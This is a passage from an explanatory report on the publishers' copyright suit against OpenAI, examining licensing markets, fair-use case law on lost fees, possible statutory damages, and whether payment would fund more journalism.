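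Buyers who reject a publisher's price can turn to data brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily, which crawl the web and sell what they collect to AI developers and other businesses. Exa charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text. At that rate, Exa would have to sell 20 billion Times pages a year, or about 55 million a day, and pass all the revenue to the Times to match the low end of Amazon's payment. One estimate puts the brokers' market at about $1 billion, and Pachal reports that very little of it reaches newsrooms.

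Competition among publishers also pushes prices down. An AI system needs only one enchilada recipe to answer a request for one, so a site that charges for its recipe loses the sale to a site that doesn't. The same is true of coverage of a mayor's press conference that ten newspapers attended. An exclusive investigation should sell for more, but only until somebody rewrites it. According to PPC Land, the News plaintiffs calculated in their September brief that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost roughly $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, or less than a cent each. A rewrite may be less reliable than the original, but a broker could lawfully sell one that took only the facts.

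If judges or better blocking technology ended free copying, prices would probably rise most for reporting that buyers could not find elsewhere and least for routine news.

### Does an unpaid fee count as harm?

The existing deals also matter in court because the publishers say OpenAI's copying cost them license fees. OpenAI calls this argument circular, since it denies owing any fees. If judges counted every unpaid fee as market harm, the fourth fair use factor would favor the copyright owner in every case, because nobody who relies on fair use has paid. But a company could undermine a working market for licenses by refusing to buy if judges ignored unpaid fees entirely.

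The Second Circuit addressed the problem in 1994, in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*. A Texaco scientist had photocopied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* and kept them in his files. Companies could already buy permission for such copies from the Copyright Clearance Center, which collects fees for publishers. The court acknowledged the risk of circular reasoning, so it counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed." The market for photocopying licenses qualified, so the lost fees weighed against Texaco.

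The Clearance Center has joined the Association of American Publishers in a brief for the plaintiffs. They argue that unpaid copying defeats the goals of copyright where licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable," according to Albanese. OpenAI's contracts with publishers and the Times's agreement with Amazon are useful evidence for them, since in both cases publishers and AI companies agreed on terms.

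But Texaco's scientist made the copies to have them on hand to read, which the court did not consider transformative. In 2006 the same court ruled on a use that it did consider transformative. Dorling Kindersley, a book publisher, had reproduced seven images from Grateful Dead posters and tickets in a history of the band, after failing to agree on a fee with their owner. The court held that copyright owners cannot claim a market for transformative uses by selling licenses in it, so Dorling Kindersley's payments to other owners for images made no difference. OpenAI can argue that its contracts with News Corp and others make no difference either.

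Judges Alsup and Chhabria, who ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training was fair use, both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. Alsup accepted that a market for training licenses might develop but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. Chhabria said counting the fees would make the reasoning circular. Both had already found the training highly transformative.

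Judge Bibas did count a lost market for training data when he ruled against Ross, which copied Westlaw's legal summaries. He had at first been unsure whether Thomson Reuters meant to license them for AI training, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Breaking court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI*. Bibas had found that Ross's use was not transformative, and in all five cases the treatment of lost fees followed from the judge's view of the purpose of the copying. The Amazon deal therefore can't save the Times's claim about training if Stein finds training transformative, but it will probably hurt OpenAI if he doesn't.

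The publishers' argument about lost licensing fees is stronger for retrieval than for training. OpenAI has more trouble showing that retrieval is transformative, and companies are already buying licenses for it, sometimes article by article. Sag thinks licensing cannot work at the scale that training requires, but even he accepts that a market can exist for concentrated sources such as Reddit.

These rules give both sides a reason to write contracts with the lawsuit in mind. A publisher can accept a low price for training because the contract is evidence that a market exists. An AI company can call the same payment a fee for access so that it isn't evidence of a market for training. Stein should check what a contract permits before treating its price as the price of a training license.

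### What a court could award

If the publishers win, they can seek either their actual losses plus any of the defendants' profits from the infringement, or statutory damages. Lost license fees might be modest. If OpenAI should have paid the top Amazon rate every year from 2020 through 2026, the Times would have lost $175 million. In its complaint, the Times claims "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages," and a figure that large would probably come mostly from statutory damages.

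Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the defendant infringed willfully, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Currier (2025) reproduces. The total depends on what counts as a work. Of the 10.8 million articles in the case, 6,030,928 are the Times's, and the rest belong to the other News plaintiffs.

| What a judge might count | Number of works | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
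|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every article the News plaintiffs assert | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |
| Articles their experts say OpenAI trained on | 6.3 million | $4.7 billion | $189 billion | $945 billion |
| Daily issues of the Times, 1928–2024 | About 35,000 | $26 million | $1.05 billion | $5.25 billion |
| Ten years of one daily newspaper | 3,650 | $2.7 million | $109.5 million | $547.5 million |

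The trillion-dollar figure is unrealistic because a jury may choose any amount within the range, judges can reduce a grossly excessive award, and no company could pay that much. The minimum matters more because a jury generally can't go below it. If jurors found that OpenAI had infringed 6.3 million separate works, they would have to award at least $4.7 billion even if they thought the publishers had lost very little.

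The actual number of works could be smaller, because an owner can usually claim statutory damages only for works it registered with the Copyright Office before the infringement began or soon after publication. The law also allows only one award per work, however many times the defendants copied it, so OpenAI's several copies of the Marlow Falls story would result in one award.

#### One article or one newspaper?

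The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages should be counted per article rather than per issue. The Times is suing over an average of about 170 articles from each day's paper, so that ruling would multiply its potential damages by about 170.

The defendants' best argument is that copyright law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. In 2010 the Second Circuit allowed only one damages award per album when the owners had chosen to issue the songs as albums. But in 2016 it approved separate awards for songs that people could also buy individually.

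The Times publishes articles online individually, so a reader can open the Marlow Falls investigation without seeing anything else from that day's paper. That makes the case for counting recent articles separately quite strong. The case is weaker for the two-thirds of Times works from before 1981, which first appeared only as parts of printed issues. The publishers can answer that readers could also find those articles individually in the Times's digital archive by the time OpenAI copied them. Stein could conceivably count new and old articles differently, but the minimum would still be very large.

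#### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case. According to The Epoch Times' *OpenAI must face copyright infringement* (2025), the settlement covered around 500,000 books, which works out to about $3,000 per book. That is four times the statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum for willful infringement.

At $3,000 per work, the rate in Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, 6.3 million Times articles would cost $18.9 billion. If each issue counted as one work instead, 35,000 issues would cost $105 million. Neither figure is a good prediction, because a book usually takes far longer to write than an article and Anthropic was paying for pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that its training was fair use, so the settlement is better evidence of what piracy can cost a company than of what it would pay for training.

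A company might settle even when it expects to win, because a 5 percent chance of paying the Times the minimum for all 6 million of its articles is an expected loss of about $226 million, or roughly ten years of Amazon's payments. Kelly predicts that OpenAI will settle with the Times and will want to do so before it goes public. The Times also has a reason to settle, since losing would weaken its position in negotiations with every other AI company.

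### Large and small publishers

Large publishers would receive most of the money under almost any of these arrangements. The Times owns about 56 percent of the articles the News plaintiffs are suing over, so it would receive more than half of an award that paid the same amount for each article. The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting would receive far less, regardless of how important their reporting is.

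Contracts also favor publishers that can afford to negotiate and sue. Kelly says big publishers have lawyers, small ones mostly want AI products to help readers find them, and those in the middle have neither advantage. New deals have become harder to get. Pachal quotes Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who considers the market for deals with AI model makers effectively closed, and a publishing executive who says talks with AI companies have nearly stopped.

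Marketplaces let a small newspaper sell AI companies access to its articles without a negotiator, but at current prices it would earn very little. If a paper published 3,000 articles a year and AI companies fetched each one 1,000 times, it would earn $3,000 at Exa's rate, well below a reporter's monthly pay in most newsrooms. A small paper that raised its price or blocked crawlers might also lose readers who would have found it through AI answers.

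Collective licensing could give small publishers more bargaining power. A group of them is developing common terms under a standard called RSL, but a collective still has to find willing buyers. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata, which promises publishers a share of its AI revenue, had not yet paid any publishers.

### Established and new AI developers

Annual contracts would protect the largest AI companies from competition more than pay per use would. Ten contracts at the top of Amazon's price range would cost $250 million a year, which a company like Microsoft could afford and most start-ups could not. Under pay per use, a start-up that answered a million questions a month, using five articles for each answer, would pay $5,000 a month at a tenth of a cent per article.

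The Justice Department's warning that only the richest companies could afford licenses is therefore more convincing for training than for retrieval. A company has to train a model before customers can use it, so it would have to pay for the archive before it had any revenue, rather than paying as customers asked questions. A willing publisher could charge start-ups less or accept a share of their future income.

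New companies would be at a further disadvantage if courts required payment only for future training. OpenAI could keep selling models trained on articles it hadn't paid for, while newer rivals had to pay for training articles. Damages for past copying would reduce OpenAI's advantage, but a large enough award could weaken one of the few companies able to compete with Google and Microsoft.

### Would reporters see the money?

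The Times usually owns the copyright in what its staff write, so a reporter has no automatic right to a share of license income. Even if the Times gave its newsroom all of Amazon's payment, its more than 3,000 journalists would receive at most about $8,300 each a year. Some publishers do share this income, including the French newspaper Le Monde, which has agreed to give its journalists a quarter. A quarter of Amazon's payment would be about $2,100 a year for each Times journalist.

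Book authors are in a stronger position because they generally keep their copyrights and license them to publishers. By default, the Bartz settlement split payments for most general-interest books evenly between author and publisher.

Freelance journalists can own their copyrights too. In *New York Times v. Tasini*, six freelancers sued over 21 articles they had written for the Times and two other publications between 1990 and 1993. The publishers had let companies such as LexisNexis put the articles into electronic databases without asking the writers or paying them more. The Supreme Court ruled for the freelancers in 2001, 7 to 2.

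The publishers had argued that the databases contained a revised version of each newspaper issue, which the law allowed them to make. The justices disagreed because users found and read each article separately. The Times now benefits from similar reasoning when it asks for damages on each article, although the two cases involve different parts of the copyright statute.

Winning did not guarantee freelancers much income. The Times began removing their articles from databases unless they gave up their claims, and publishers increasingly required new contracts that covered electronic use. Freelancers who signed such contracts probably cannot demand a share of an AI deal, but those who wrote for the Times before the contracts became common may still own rights that the Times would need to license their articles to Amazon or collect damages for them.

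Sulzberger's argument that payment sustains journalism depends on what publishers do with the money. They could hire reporters, but copyright law doesn't require them to, and they could also pay dividends or reduce debt.

### Would payment produce more reporting?

Two economists have taken opposite sides in the lawsuit. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, joined a brief for the plaintiffs, according to Hendrix. Joshua Gans, a professor of strategic management at the University of Toronto, filed one of the 20 briefs that OpenAI quotes, according to Rijo.

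Stiglitz worries that good information benefits many people who do not pay for it. In a 2025 working paper with Màxim Ventura-Bolet, he modeled news producers who earn money from visits. If people use AI instead of visiting, and intellectual property protection is weak, producers may cut back on true information, and a larger share of what remains can be false.

The Marlow Falls investigation shows how this could happen. Suppose it costs $200,000 and brings in $250,000 from readers and advertisers. If AI answers take 30 percent of that revenue, the newspaper receives $175,000, which is $25,000 less than the investigation costs, and has a financial reason to drop it. The town may then lose the chance to repair a dangerous bridge, a repair that could be worth millions.

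A license would help only if the Times earned more by doing the investigation. Amazon's reported annual fee does not obviously depend on whether the Times publishes one more investigation. Payment per use does reward additional work, but at a tenth of a cent per fetch, the Times would need 25 million fetches to cover the $25,000. Articles about celebrities or phones would probably earn more than the investigation.

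Payment for old articles is an even weaker incentive. A fee paid now can't increase the amount of reporting done in 1975, though money from the archive could help fund current reporting, and publishers may invest more if they expect to charge for today's work later. The economic argument is therefore strongest for new reporting, which AI companies mostly use through retrieval, and weakest for much of the archive in the lawsuit.

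In a 2024 economics paper, Gans found that copyright protection for the original creators makes society better off when AI models are small enough for their makers to negotiate with the owners of the training material. His research therefore does not support a rule that AI companies should never pay. For large models, whose makers cannot negotiate this way, the effect of protection depends on how much the AI harms creators and how much their work improves the training.

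Gans proposed an alternative, similar to fair use, that applies after training. A company could train a model without permission, and creators who lost profits because of the model could claim compensation. He found that this can leave society better off than a traditional system of rights. It avoids billions of negotiations before training but still makes companies pay for serious harm.

The harm is hard to prove. Gans concedes that nobody can measure lost profits perfectly and that smaller creators may still struggle to get what they are due. OpenAI's expert Avi Goldfarb, a colleague and frequent co-author of Gans's, found no effect on visits to the Times. If a court accepted his study, the newspaper might receive nothing under this system. The local paper in Marlow Falls might have lost more readers, but it could hardly afford to hire an economist to prove the loss.

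Stiglitz and Gans agree more than their places in the lawsuit suggest. Both accept that AI can reduce the incentive to create new work, and Gans's system would pay publishers that have good evidence of lost profits. They differ mainly on who should bear the burden of uncertainty. If AI companies need permission first, society may lose useful models because negotiations fail, but making publishers prove their losses afterwards may mean that reporting disappears before anyone can show that AI was the cause.
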